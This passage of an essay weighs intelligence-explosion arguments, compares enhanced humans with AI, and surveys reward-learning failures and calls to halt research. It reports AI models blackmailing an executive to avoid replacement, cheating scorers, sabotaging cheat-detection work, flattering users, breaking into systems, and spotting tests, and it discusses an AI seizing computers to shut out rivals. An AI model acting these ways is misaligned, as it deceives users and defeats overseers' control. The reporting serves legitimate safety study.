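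Yudkowsky admitted that the analogy was inexact, because uranium atoms split the same way every time, whereas an AI can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice. He therefore didn't expect smooth growth at a rate anyone could calculate, and suggested asking only what the average *k* would be.

### A program, an upload and a gene-edited person

All three kinds of superhuman mind could take part in such a loop. A program can edit its own code or design a better successor. An upload can experiment on copies of itself. A gene-edited person can become a geneticist and find better edits, but those edits help only children not yet conceived.

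| Mind | Time for one round | Rounds in a century | How to get a second one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | About six months, if it has to train a successor | 200 | Copy the file |
| Upload running 1,000 times as fast as a brain | Under two days for five years of its own work | About 20,000 | Copy the file |
| Gene-edited person | About 25 years | 4 | Another pregnancy and another education |

The six-month figure comes from *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026), which assumes that delay between an improvement in AI and its effect on further AI research. The thousandfold speed is an example from the FAQ.

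A gene-edited family could have a higher *k* than a program and still fall far behind it. If the family's first gain is 10 points and its *k* is 1.5, each generation of geneticists makes a bigger improvement than the last, and the family gains 81 points in four rounds, which take a century. A program with the same first gain and a *k* of only 1 passes 81 points in its ninth round, after four and a half years. The family would still fall far behind if its first members were much cleverer, because their children would still need about 25 years to grow up and train.

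Burtsev reached a similar conclusion mathematically. In his model, an advantage can multiply by no more than *k* in each development cycle, however much research people do.

Iterated embryo selection would shorten each round by breeding several generations in the laboratory. But embryos can't do research, so the people choosing among them would be no cleverer in the fifth round than in the first. The procedure therefore increases *a* but does not change *k*.

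Copying is a separate advantage that holds even when *k* is zero. A thousand copies of one upload, each running a thousand times as fast as a brain, would do a million years of thinking every year, even if none of them improved. If one copy spent ten years of its own time learning engineering, it could be copied again, and each new copy would have the whole skill. A gene-edited engineer would have to teach pupils, who would take years to learn. Those pupils needn't be gene-edited, so much of what she knows would spread to everyone else.

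However, fast thinking does not speed up the rest of the world. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that solved the problem of how proteins fold, ordered custom-made proteins by courier and had primitive nanotechnology about a week later. He presented this as an imagined scenario, not a forecast. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's shape, but no nanotechnology followed. This hardly refutes the scenario, because AlphaFold is a specialised program that does not make plans. But it does suggest that a lot of slow laboratory work can remain after a scientific problem is solved. An upload that had to wait for experiments, or for people to build it more computers, would lose much of its thousandfold advantage.

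### Hanson's objection

In June 2006, Robin Hanson replied on the Extropians' mailing list to a draft of Yudkowsky's chapter. *Two draft papers* (Hanson 2006) praised the companion chapter on biases, but Hanson said he got stuck on the idea that one fairly isolated AI could "suddenly change from negligible to overwhelmingly powerful". Yudkowsky kept warning readers not to trust their intuitions about what an AI would want, but Hanson thought he relied almost entirely on intuition to conclude that an AI would improve very fast.

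Hanson thought an AI's ability to rewrite its code was less special than it sounded. The code is one part of a larger system that improves the AI, just as genes are one part of natural selection and culture is one part of human progress. Each system can change some of its parts more easily than others. He said Yudkowsky had not explained why the part an AI could change would matter so much more.

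He then argued that, as a general rule, growth happens in the largest system whose members can share improvements. Animals share genes by mating, so a small family gains far more from the rest of its species than from improvements that arise within the family. People share knowledge by talking, copying and trading, so a small group gains far more from everyone else than from its own inventions. If an AI could give or sell its improvements to other AIs or to people, it would be just another part of the world economy.

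Hanson concluded that one AI could leave everyone behind only if it found a far better way to produce knowledge and could share that knowledge internally far more easily than with outsiders. A modest advantage in sharing would not be enough. Ideas already move much more easily within one person's head than between people, yet most innovation comes from ideas that many people share.

Hanson accepted that growth could become very fast, but he expected the whole economy to speed up together, with no single winner. In an *IEEE Spectrum* article of June 2008, he suggested that the world economy, which then doubled about every 15 years, might one day take only a week to a month to double.

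### The 2008 debate

In November 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky began a longer debate on the blog Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects it as a book. "Foom" is their word for a sudden rise in ability.

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keep the best ones secret, and emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to make an investor believe this. The closest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed an audience the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson thought a few more key insights would not have saved the team, because useful tools also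 need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak, because a mouse helps a programmer work but doesn't improve the programmer's brain. He thought the important factor was how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement, and that this explained why human brains had taken over the world while Engelbart's team had not. Hanson answered that he didn't see why AIs should have more of this advantage than a human team with good tools.

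They agreed on much of the rest. Hanson listed conditions that affect how far ahead the winner of a competition ends up, and Yudkowsky accepted all of them and added more. The winner's lead is smaller when information leaks to rivals or firms depend on each other's products, and larger when success depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones. Yudkowsky also pointed out that designs are easy to share but computers are not, so an AI that seized all the poorly defended machines on the internet could keep other AIs off them.

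Much of their disagreement was therefore about what intelligence is made of. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights might account for most of it. Newton's calculus, for example, made a huge range of problems easier at once. Hanson expected it to come from many small pieces accumulated over a long time. He thought machines learned slowly mainly because they knew so little, so he admired Cyc, a project whose staff had spent decades typing in common-sense knowledge by hand.

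A reader, Tyrrell, thought that the reactor story helped Hanson more than Yudkowsky, because Fermi had a theory that predicted exactly when something dramatic would happen, and Hanson was the one claiming to have a theory. Another reader objected that Hanson had only drawn a rough line through a few historical events, and that this was nothing like Fermi's physics. I think both readers were right, since neither debater could calculate *k*. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) presented the returns on reinvesting intelligence as a set of open questions. One of these, according to *New report*, a post about that paper, is whether to expect one project or the whole economy to take off.

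Since then each man has proved partly right about how AI would develop. Today's leading models use one general learning method, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected than to Cyc. But they also needed an enormous amount of human knowledge, and thousands of engineers supplied the improvements. So far, information has leaked about as fast as Hanson thought it would. Google researchers published the central design, the transformer, in 2017, and every competitor could use it. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the field for only about a year after its release in March 2023.

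But his condition about internal sharing looks easier to meet now than it did in 2006. A company can put exact copies of a trained model on a million computers, while a rival has to rediscover the method or train its own model on the first model's answers. Hanson's rule also offers ordinary people only limited reassurance. If a thousand AIs shared every improvement with each other, none of them could rule alone, but people who could not use those improvements would still fall behind them all.

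### What AI companies report about AI research

Nobody in 2008 could measure the loop because no AI contributed much to AI research. Now several do. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected the companies' figures in September 2026:

- Anthropic's technical staff estimated that its model Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive.
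- The amount of code that each Anthropic engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.
- When Anthropic compared the model's research decisions with those of its human researchers, the model did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.
- OpenAI said that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

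These figures show heavy use of AI, but they are weaker evidence of faster discovery. Engineers can add eight times as much code without having eight times as many good ideas, and a 100-fold increase may start from a very small base. People also misjudge their own speed. In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 19%. Technical workers surveyed by METR in 2026 put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times, well below Anthropic's figure.

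Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, tried to estimate the loop's strength from such numbers. They multiplied three quantities: the effect of research effort on algorithms, the effect of better algorithms on AI, and the effect of better AI on research effort. If the product is above 1, AI progress keeps accelerating even without more people or computers. If it is below 1, growth from the loop alone gradually stops.

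They measured AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. They took the first quantity to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had each roughly tripled every year, and estimated the second at about 6.5. The third must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so one more point on the index must make AI research at least about 15% more productive.

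To see whether it does, they compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. Early evidence did not clearly show that AI was helping engineers at all then. If it now makes them four times as productive, the gain is about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. A gain of 15% per point would require AI to make them about nine times as productive.

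Dividing 9% by 15% gives a rough *k* of 0.6. At that value, a first gain eventually grows to two and a half times its original size and then stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues thought the fourfold figure was very likely too high. Using the METR survey's range, the gain is only 2% to 4% per point, and *k* falls to between 0.1 and 0.3.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the last six points had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent return would be about 26% per point, well above the threshold. There is no evidence that this happened, though the economists say the return has been increasing lately. Their estimate is good evidence that the loop was not self-sustaining over the period as a whole, but much weaker evidence about the past few months.

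Even a loop that passes the threshold might not stay above it. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need almost no computing, the total would fall by only about half. The economists call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. The need for experiments could also slow research, because testing an idea takes computing power however clever its author is. By one estimate, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs.

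The acceleration might also be narrow. AI might become extremely good at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as making code run faster, while improving slowly at everything else. A machine could then be far ahead of everyone in AI research and mathematics without the social and strategic skills that Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires. The economists think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, but they say a narrow system might become broad by discovering better ways of learning.

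### One company or all of them

Either Hanson or Yudkowsky could be right if *k* is above 1, because the loop may run through many companies. Suppose two companies each have a *k* of 0.6 on their own, so progress at either would fizzle out. Now suppose each gain at one company also leads to a gain half as large at the other, because researchers change jobs, read each other's papers or use each other's models. The combined *k* is 0.6 + 0.5, or 1.1, so progress at both companies accelerates.

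Burtsev proved the general version of this for any number of research groups. In his simulations, closely connected groups went from human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, while secretive ones took 6.1. He invented the inputs to show how the mechanism works, so these times mean little. The mechanism fits well with Hanson's rule about sharing, but it leads to a conclusion Hanson's critics might have drawn, that openness makes a single ruler less likely but may also make an intelligence explosion more likely.

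Faster progress also makes the same lead in time a larger lead in ability. If AI ability doubles every six months, a company six months ahead has twice the ability of its nearest rival. If it doubles every month, a company six months ahead has 64 times the ability. The leader can gain this advantage without lengthening its lead in time, as long as it keeps its rivals from catching up for half a year. A company that expected this would have a strong reason to stop publishing and keep its best models to itself.

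### The measurement that would settle it

The most useful measurement would be how much more research people get done with each new model than with the one before. A company could randomly assign teams the old model or the new one, with the same staff and computing power, and count the improvements that made it into the next model. If one more point on the index repeatedly raised research productivity by more than 15%, the loop would probably be self-sustaining. If the figure stayed near 9% or fell over several generations, Yudkowsky's chain reaction would look much less likely with present methods.

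The companies could do most of this now. The economists also asked them to publish how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, because nobody outside the companies knows the share spent on AI labour. Without these figures, outsiders have to judge from the overall pace of progress, which is a poor guide because more money and chips can make AI improve quickly even when *k* is well below 1. Burtsev also found that a loop with *k* just above 1 can look like ordinary progress for some time.

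To find out whether one mind could pull ahead, people would also need to track how long rivals take to match the leader. If Hanson is right, rivals will keep catching up even as AI does more of the research, but if Yudkowsky is right, at some point they will no longer be able to.

Forecasters disagree about how soon any of this might happen. In an August 2025 METR study, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective computing, which combines hardware with better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. That could happen without growth speeding up as much as the METR study described, because each improvement may still be harder to make than the last.

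## Would an enhanced human be safer than a machine?

If one mind may get so far ahead that nobody can correct it, its starting values matter a great deal. Many people would rather it began as a person, because a decent adult already knows, without anyone writing it down, not to run over pedestrians to ease traffic. Yudkowsky accepted this point in the chapter he drafted in 2006. He wrote that a nice human starts with all the moral complexity that we mean by a "friendly" decision, while programmers would have to get that complexity into a machine somehow.

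But people also start with ambition, jealousy and a capacity for cruelty, which a designed mind doesn't have to have. Engineers could also give a machine cautious decision rules and wide safety margins, which the brain never evolved. Yudkowsky concluded that whether a mind is biological or mechanical does not settle whether it is friendly.

### Fang and talon

Vinge became less sure that amplifying people was the safer route when he considered who would be amplified. Amplifying individuals, he wrote, "creates a rather sinister elite", because humans evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly. He thought much of this instinct might be out of date, since losers now copy the winners' tricks and join their enterprises, but we still have it. He suggested that a creature built from scratch might be far more benign than one "based on fang and talon".

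Vinge said only that a creature built from nothing might be more benign, and he was right to be cautious, because it would also lack the affection for our children and distress at other people's pain that evolution gave us. Bostrom's egoistic upload is like Vinge's elite, but with only one member. The person copied need not have been unusually wicked, since most selfish people behave tolerably while others can stop them.

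Today's AI systems do not fit Vinge's contrast very well, because companies train them on human writing, which contains plenty of the aggression he called "fang and talon". In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave leading models control of the e-mail at a fictional company. The messages showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of trials. Lynch and colleagues had designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to protect itself, so the figure does not show how often this would happen in ordinary use. Still, nobody had set out to build a model that would blackmail people to avoid replacement. Yudkowsky had argued in 2001 that such complicated human machinery does not appear in a program by itself, but he was not thinking of programs that learn from human writing.

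### Whether a mind survives its own improvement

Starting out human makes an enhanced mind safer only if its human qualities last, and Yudkowsky doubted that they would survive a large improvement. A brain works within narrow limits, which make it hard to extend and easy to upset. Merely changing the balance of its chemical messengers can trigger schizophrenia. Yudkowsky thought that the further anyone moved a brain from its natural design, the greater the danger of insanity, and that an insane person much cleverer than any unenhanced human would be a global catastrophic risk. When he considered how much damage an evil augmented human could do, he first asked whether such a person would be creative enough to build a self-improving AI. If so, enhancing humans would not avoid the dangers of machine superintelligence.

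Neurologists have seen a mild version of this problem. Some drugs for Parkinson's disease imitate dopamine, a chemical that the brain uses both to control movement and to respond to rewards. In a study of about 3,000 patients, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues reported in 2010 that 17% of patients taking these drugs had a problem with compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sex, compared with 7% of the others. The doctors wanted to restore movement, but the treatment also seems to have changed what some patients wanted. These patients were sick rather than enhanced, and the compulsions often fade when doctors reduce the dose, but the study suggests that changing an ability can also change motives.

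Embryo selection should carry much less of this risk, since the parents could have had any of the embryos anyway. In 2018 Jeanne Savage and colleagues found that genetic variants associated with higher intelligence tended to go with a lower risk of schizophrenia and attention disorders, and with a somewhat higher risk of autism. So there is little reason to fear that selecting for a few points of IQ would drive people mad, but we can infer almost nothing from the finding about a brain rebuilt to be superhuman.

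Vinge raised a slower danger that applies even if the enhancement works perfectly. A mind that lived for thousands of years would have to keep growing, or it would end up like a repeating tape loop. He wondered what fellow-feeling it could have with the person it used to be once it had grown enough. It might well have less for the rest of us. Yudkowsky argued that a mind would refuse a pill that made it enjoy murder, but this offers little reassurance here, because people's values often change gradually without their choosing it.

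### When more people can do great harm

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu raised a different worry in 2008, which applies even if nobody becomes superhuman. They argued that it is much easier to do great harm than great good. Science is putting weapons that could kill millions within reach of small groups and eventually of single people, and cognitive enhancement would speed science up. In a population of billions, a few people will want to use such weapons. The danger would go away only if humanity as a whole became more moral, and nobody yet knows how to make that happen. They concluded that until effective moral enhancement exists, cognitive enhancement would make things worse in at least this respect.

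Suppose, for illustration, that only people with an IQ of at least 145 could build a certain weapon. If the average IQ were 100, about one person in 740 could build it. If the average rose to 110, about one in 100 could, roughly seven times as many. If the malicious share stayed the same, the number of malicious people able to build the weapon would also rise about sevenfold, as would the number of people able to work on defences.

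These increases cancel out only if defence is as easy as attack. Suppose there were ten dangerous people before the change, each with a 1% chance of succeeding in any year. The chance of at least one success in a year would be about 10%. With 73 such people, it would be 52%. To keep the risk at 10%, the additional defenders would have to stop about six in every seven attacks that would otherwise succeed.

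In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2010) rejected Persson and Savulescu's claim that it is easier to harm people than to save them. They had cited the gunman who killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007, and wrote that one can almost never save that many in the same time. Harris answered with the example of a passenger who overpowered a bomber on a flight to Detroit in December 2009, probably saving all 290 people on board. He also cited the smallpox vaccine, which has saved enormous numbers of lives.

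In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) replied that the passenger could save an aeroplane only because someone was about to blow it up, while most drivers could plough into a crowd any day they liked. They compared a human life to a house of cards, which needs nearly all its cards to stand and falls when somebody removes one. A single act could end all worthwhile life on Earth for ever, but no single act could guarantee that it continues. Their argument was the stronger one, and Harris had already written that safety cannot be ensured.

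Harris had a stronger argument about incompetence. Rees had warned that one "global village idiot" with modern technology could be too many. Kinder motives would not stop such a person from making a fatal mistake, but a better mind might. Harris also complained that while we waited for moral enhancement, people would die of things that faster science might have prevented. Persson and Savulescu replied that they had never asked anyone to wait. They wanted both kinds of research, with some of the extra scientific effort going into moral enhancement.

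In *The perils of failing to enhance*, Fenton (2010) pointed out that Persson and Savulescu could hardly have asked for a halt, because their own remedy, moral enhancement, depends on scientific progress. They had compared enhancement to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain, and said it would be almost crazy to enter. Fenton thought the comparison worked only for people who already live well. People who face disease or crop failure could gain a great deal, and humanity might not survive a problem such as climate change without cleverer scientists. In *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Gordon and Ragonese also objected that the proposal threatens to delay moral enhancement.

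Other critics doubted whether moral enhancement was a clear enough goal. Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry*, argued that calling a change in someone's feelings "moral" assumes a disputed account of morality, and that alcohol and ecstasy might also count as moral enhancers. Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, argued that aiming at better thinking always involves partly aiming at better morals, because some moral goods are essential to thinking well. Harris argued that racism, for example, rests largely on false beliefs that education can correct. Persson and Savulescu accepted that education helps, but pointed out that people often fail to do what they know is right.

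In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, the blogger tsvibt (2025) defends human intelligence amplification with a test from the literature on enhancement. tsvibt argues that making people less intelligent would not lower the risk of catastrophe, and that today's level is unlikely to be exactly the best one, so raising it would probably lower the risk. tsvibt admits that this is not really a proof. Persson and Savulescu might well deny the first premise, because they suspect that technology has been doing more harm than good since it gave us the means to destroy ourselves. The test also concerns intelligence across many people, so it gives little reason to think that one person far more intelligent than everyone else would be safe.

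AI could produce the feared effect much sooner than genes or drugs could. Anyone with access to a capable system can attempt things that were previously beyond them, without waiting for an enhanced child to grow up. The company that makes the system can at least train it to refuse dangerous requests, though this may not always work. Parents who select an embryo for intelligence have no comparable control over the adult's choices.

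### How clever people behave

Harris expected better thinking to improve behaviour, and studies of ordinary people give him some support. In 2012 Thomas Frisell and colleagues compared the intelligence test scores of about 700,000 Swedish men at military conscription with their later criminal records. Men with lower scores were more likely to have been convicted of a violent crime. The association was about half as strong between full brothers, so family background explained only part of it.

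Cleverer people also cooperate more in some experiments. These typically use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In 2008 the economist Garett Jones reviewed such experiments at American universities and found that students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every 100-point increase in their university's average entrance-test score. However, the universities may also have differed in many other ways.

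Eugenio Proto and colleagues ran a more direct test, published in 2019. They sorted players into groups by score on an intelligence test and had them play repeatedly. High-scoring and low-scoring groups began by cooperating about equally often, but the high-scoring groups came to cooperate almost all the time, while cooperation in the low-scoring groups declined. When the researchers made each series of games likely to end sooner, the difference disappeared.

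The players with higher scores thus seem to have cooperated largely because they saw that it would benefit them. This is reassuring only about clever people who must go on living with everyone else, because a person who could take over the planet would have little to gain from anyone's future cooperation.

Intelligence does not guarantee decency. The American psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave IQ tests to the Nazi leaders on trial at Nuremberg, and nearly all scored above average, with Hermann Göring at 138. High scores are hardly surprising among politicians, generals and officials, and they do not show that intelligence made these men cruel. The criminologist James Oleson surveyed several hundred people with an average IQ of almost 150, and they admitted to more offences than a comparison group. He relied on volunteers and self-reports, but his result suggests that court records may miss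 some clever offenders.

### Smiles and smiley faces

Another argument against trusting machines is that people have to tell them what to value. Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin, thought people could do this by training them. In a 2001 article he proposed building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines learned into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values, so that human happiness would reward them and human unhappiness would punish them.

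Yudkowsky used this proposal as his example of technical failure and compared it to a story about the US Army, which supposedly trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network did well until someone noticed that it had learned to recognise the weather, because the tank photographs were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones. The story may be a legend, as nobody has traced the original experiment. Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligence with Hibbard's values might similarly fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

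On 5 June 2006 Hibbard replied on several mailing lists. He said that he had never proposed using a network like the army's, and that any superintelligence would recognise people at least as well as we do and would not be fooled by a smiley face. He also objected that Yudkowsky was attacking an old idea. In 2004 Hibbard had replaced the hard-wired values with two learning processes that would continue for as long as the machine ran. One would learn to recognise humans and their happiness, guided by whether humans agreed with its judgements. The other would learn how to act, with happiness as the reward.

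Yudkowsky answered the next day that any network could fail this way. Even one the size of a galaxy, trained on the same photographs, could have learned to recognize the weather, as the army's did. An AI can't review its code and reject it for doing the wrong thing, he argued, because the AI is the code. While the AI is too weak to fill the galaxy with smiley faces, its trainers have no chance to mark that as a mistake. Once it is able to, their frowns are too few to outweigh the smiley faces.

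On 12 June Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence could tell a smiley from a human smile but might still put them in the same category when deciding what to value. His case depends on this distinction. In his example, the training set has three human smiles marked "plus" and twelve other things, such as dogs and boats, marked "minus". The machine later meets 18 new items, including two human smiles and three smiley faces. It could mark only the human smiles "plus", or the smiley faces as well, and either choice fits the training set perfectly.

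There are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways to divide the new items, and the training set alone rules out none of them. Something in the learner has to favor one division over the others, and a designer who doesn't understand how the machine learned the first set cannot know how it will divide the second. Yudkowsky thought Hibbard's newer design only moved the problem, because the machine might make tiny molecular speakers that play "Yes! Good job!" instead of making smiley faces.

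Hibbard's last message, on 15 June, defended reinforcement learning, the framework for all his designs. In this framework, an agent tries things, receives a reward or a penalty, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. Hibbard said that reinforcement learning defines a problem and leaves open the choice of algorithm. He saw evolution as one solution, since survival rewards useful mutations, and the human brain as another. In his view, Yudkowsky had refuted one kind of algorithm and treated that as refuting the whole framework. Hibbard complained in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with feed-forward neural networks, which pass information through their layers in only one direction.

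Hibbard was right that the army story proved nothing about reinforcement learning in general. But he had contributed to the confusion in 2001 by using the phrase "supervised learning", which to most computer scientists means learning from labelled examples. He had meant only that outside trainers gave the rewards.

Hibbard also accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by assuming that a machine could be clever enough to rule the galaxy but unable to recognise a face. He wrote that humans agree almost unanimously about what a human is, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to agree with them if it were rewarded for doing so. This is a good answer to the claim that machines would fail to learn our concepts, but it assumes that the reward tracks human agreement. A machine that can influence the people giving the reward, or the equipment that records it, may have easier ways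 to get it.

In the end, neither man fully vouched for his own design. Hibbard said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 paper. He did not believe anyone could prove that a machine would stay friendly forever, so making that "more likely" was about the best a design could do. The Transhumanist FAQ had referred readers to Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, but he wrote that he could not think of any particular positive proposal in it that he still considered correct, except perhaps some standard mathematics.

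### What trained machines have done since

OpenAI later accidentally ran something close to Hibbard's experiment. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, using a training signal that included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-up expresses approval much as a smile does. The new version was better at getting approval but less helpful, because it flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew it within days and explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that the ratings had probably weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

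Programming tasks give clearer evidence because a computer scores them. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes several ways OpenAI's o3 cheated. In a test of how fast its program ran, o3 found the right answer inside the scoring software and returned it. It cheated in about 30% of attempts on one set of research tasks, but in fewer than 1% on a broader set. When METR asked o3 afterwards whether such behaviour matched what the user wanted, it answered no all ten times.

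That answer would have surprised both Hibbard and Yudkowsky in 2006. Hibbard was right that a capable machine would learn what people mean, since the model understood the task and could correctly classify its own cheating. But the model still went after the score despite knowing what the user wanted, so Yudkowsky was right that intelligence alone would not fix the problem.

A model that learns to cheat can also start to misbehave in other ways. For *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to do harmful things that nobody had trained it to do. When the researchers asked it to work on software for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time. Telling the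 model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks prevented most of the wider harm, though the model still cheated. Few people would have guessed this remedy without running the experiment.

Similar behaviour has now caused trouble outside the laboratory. In July 2026, a large group of AI agents broke into another company's systems during a security test. METR concluded in an August report that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, which nobody had asked them to do.

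None of these systems has pursued one fixed goal in every situation, as Yudkowsky's smiley-maker would. Their makers could also withdraw or retrain them after noticing the problem, which would be impossible in Yudkowsky's scenario. Training often produces behaviour that the designers did not intend, even in models that understand the intention, but this evidence does not establish what a superintelligence trained in this way would do.

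### Which comparison the evidence allows

The evidence suggests that a modestly enhanced human would be safer than a machine. An adult who had been selected as an embryo for intelligence would still be within the range of people already alive, and societies have long experience with clever people. They could not copy themselves or think a thousand times faster, and would need allies to do much harm. Much of this safety therefore comes from limited power rather than good character. Greater enhancement would remove those limits and might also damage the person's character.

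Nobody has yet observed a radically enhanced human. The Swedish crime figures and the cooperation experiments cover ordinary people, so extending their trends to a mind far beyond Einstein's would be a guess. Vinge's fear of a sinister elite is also a guess, though a reasonable one, given how people with unchecked power have often behaved.

Machines are easier to study than enhanced humans. Researchers can place the same model in thousands of staged temptations, change its training and try again. It would be wrong to do this to a child, or to an upload if it was conscious. But tests only show how a machine acts while people can still stop it, and some models' written reasoning already includes remarks that a situation looks like a test. We can't be sure that a machine that behaves well in tests, or a person who behaves well before gaining great power, would still do so once nobody could stop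 them.

The evidence supports trusting a slightly enhanced person over a powerful machine trained by today's methods, but it is not enough to rank a radically enhanced person against a carefully designed machine. In 2006 Yudkowsky had no strong confidence that a Friendly AI would be safer than an augmented human, though he chose to work on AI. By 2025 he had seen much more of AI systems, though nobody had yet built a radically enhanced person, and he was recommending augmentation.

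## Prohibition or choosing the order in which technologies arrive

If nobody can guarantee the values of a superhuman machine or a radically enhanced person, one option is to make neither. Another is to try to develop defences before the dangerous technologies arrive. Writers in the early 2000s argued for both options, while the Singularity Institute planned to build a safe superintelligence before somebody careless built a dangerous one.

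### Giving up the research

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued for stopping the development of dangerous technologies in his Wired article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (2000). He treated genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics as one problem because their products might copy themselves. An engineered germ released in a single accident could spread everywhere, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and government laboratories, but Joy feared that knowledge alone would soon be enough for mass destruction, and companies were developing the new technologies for profit.

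Joy considered moving into space, but that would leave most people behind, and the dangers might follow those who left. Drexler had proposed a nanotechnological immune system to protect all life on Earth, but Joy thought it might attack what it was supposed to defend, as a faulty immune system does. He concluded that the only realistic choice was "relinquishment", which meant limiting dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

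Joy's model was the American decision to give up biological weapons, followed by the international convention of 1972. The Americans had reasoned that such weapons were hard to invent but easy to copy, so inventing them would make everyone less safe, including the inventors. The precedent is weaker than Joy suggested. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme, as President Yeltsin admitted in 1992. The United States also gave up fairly little, since it kept its nuclear weapons.

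Joy knew technologies with ordinary commercial uses would be harder to police. He wanted a system like the one for biological weapons, but far larger, although the 1972 convention had no inspectors. He also wanted scientists to swear an oath and to report violations even if doing so harmed them personally.

The environmental writer Bill McKibben proposed a narrower refusal in his book *Enough* (2003). Salon's *Human beings, as currently constituted, are good enough* (2003) explained that he was less afraid of a genetic dictatorship than of improvements that parents would want. According to Leonardo Digital Reviews, he accepted gene therapy that affects only the patient, but rejected germline engineering and the most destructive possibilities of robotics and nanotechnology.

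*Random Genes vs. Designer Kids* is a debate between McKibben and Ronald Bailey, who wrote for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, over whether germline engineering would take away a child's freedom. McKibben called it the most grievous infringement of liberty anyone had yet proposed and expected libertarians to agree with him eventually, but Bailey did not agree. Children don't consent to random genes either, so McKibben's objection has to be to the parents' control over the child rather than the child's lack of choice.

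McKibben thought people could stop because some had stopped before, citing the Amish, China's withdrawal from sea trade in 1424, and Japan's ban on guns in the early 1600s. NetFuture quotes his view that humans are unique because "we can restrain ourselves". But Martinovich (2003), in *'Please, sir, could I have less?'*, pointed out McKibben's own admission that only authoritarian governments had held back progress with even modest success. Japan's restraint also ended badly, when American warships arrived in 1853 with much better guns. A country that gave up AI on its own would fear something similar.

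*What is Transhumanism?* lists the usual replies to Joy: a worldwide ban was unrealistic, the technologies' benefits were enormous, the poorest people might accept more risk for a better life, and a ban could even increase the danger by delaying defences and weakening the countries that obeyed it. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, thought the technologies were inevitable and proposed ethical guidelines and oversight rather than a ban.

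The handbook also covers the harm done by delay. About 150,000 people die every day, so delaying life-extending medicine by one week would mean a million more deaths. This estimate assumes that the medicine would eventually prevent nearly every death, and it leaves out the chance that haste will cause a catastrophe. Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning one without an existential disaster. By that rule, a delay of a few years is worthwhile if it makes us noticeably safer.

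### A treaty and an agency

Annas and colleagues wanted to outlaw two acts without restricting most research. Countries that joined their Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species would have to prohibit anyone from starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo, or with an embryo, egg or sperm with deliberate, inheritable alterations. They would also have to supervise fertility clinics, and could not exempt themselves from any clause. The draft does not forbid parents from choosing among unaltered embryos, the only kind of genetic enhancement that clinics now sell.

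The lawyers wanted the ban to be international because scientists and laboratories can move abroad. A ban would also shift the burden of proof, as Annas wanted, because supporters of an experiment would first have to persuade legislators to change the law.

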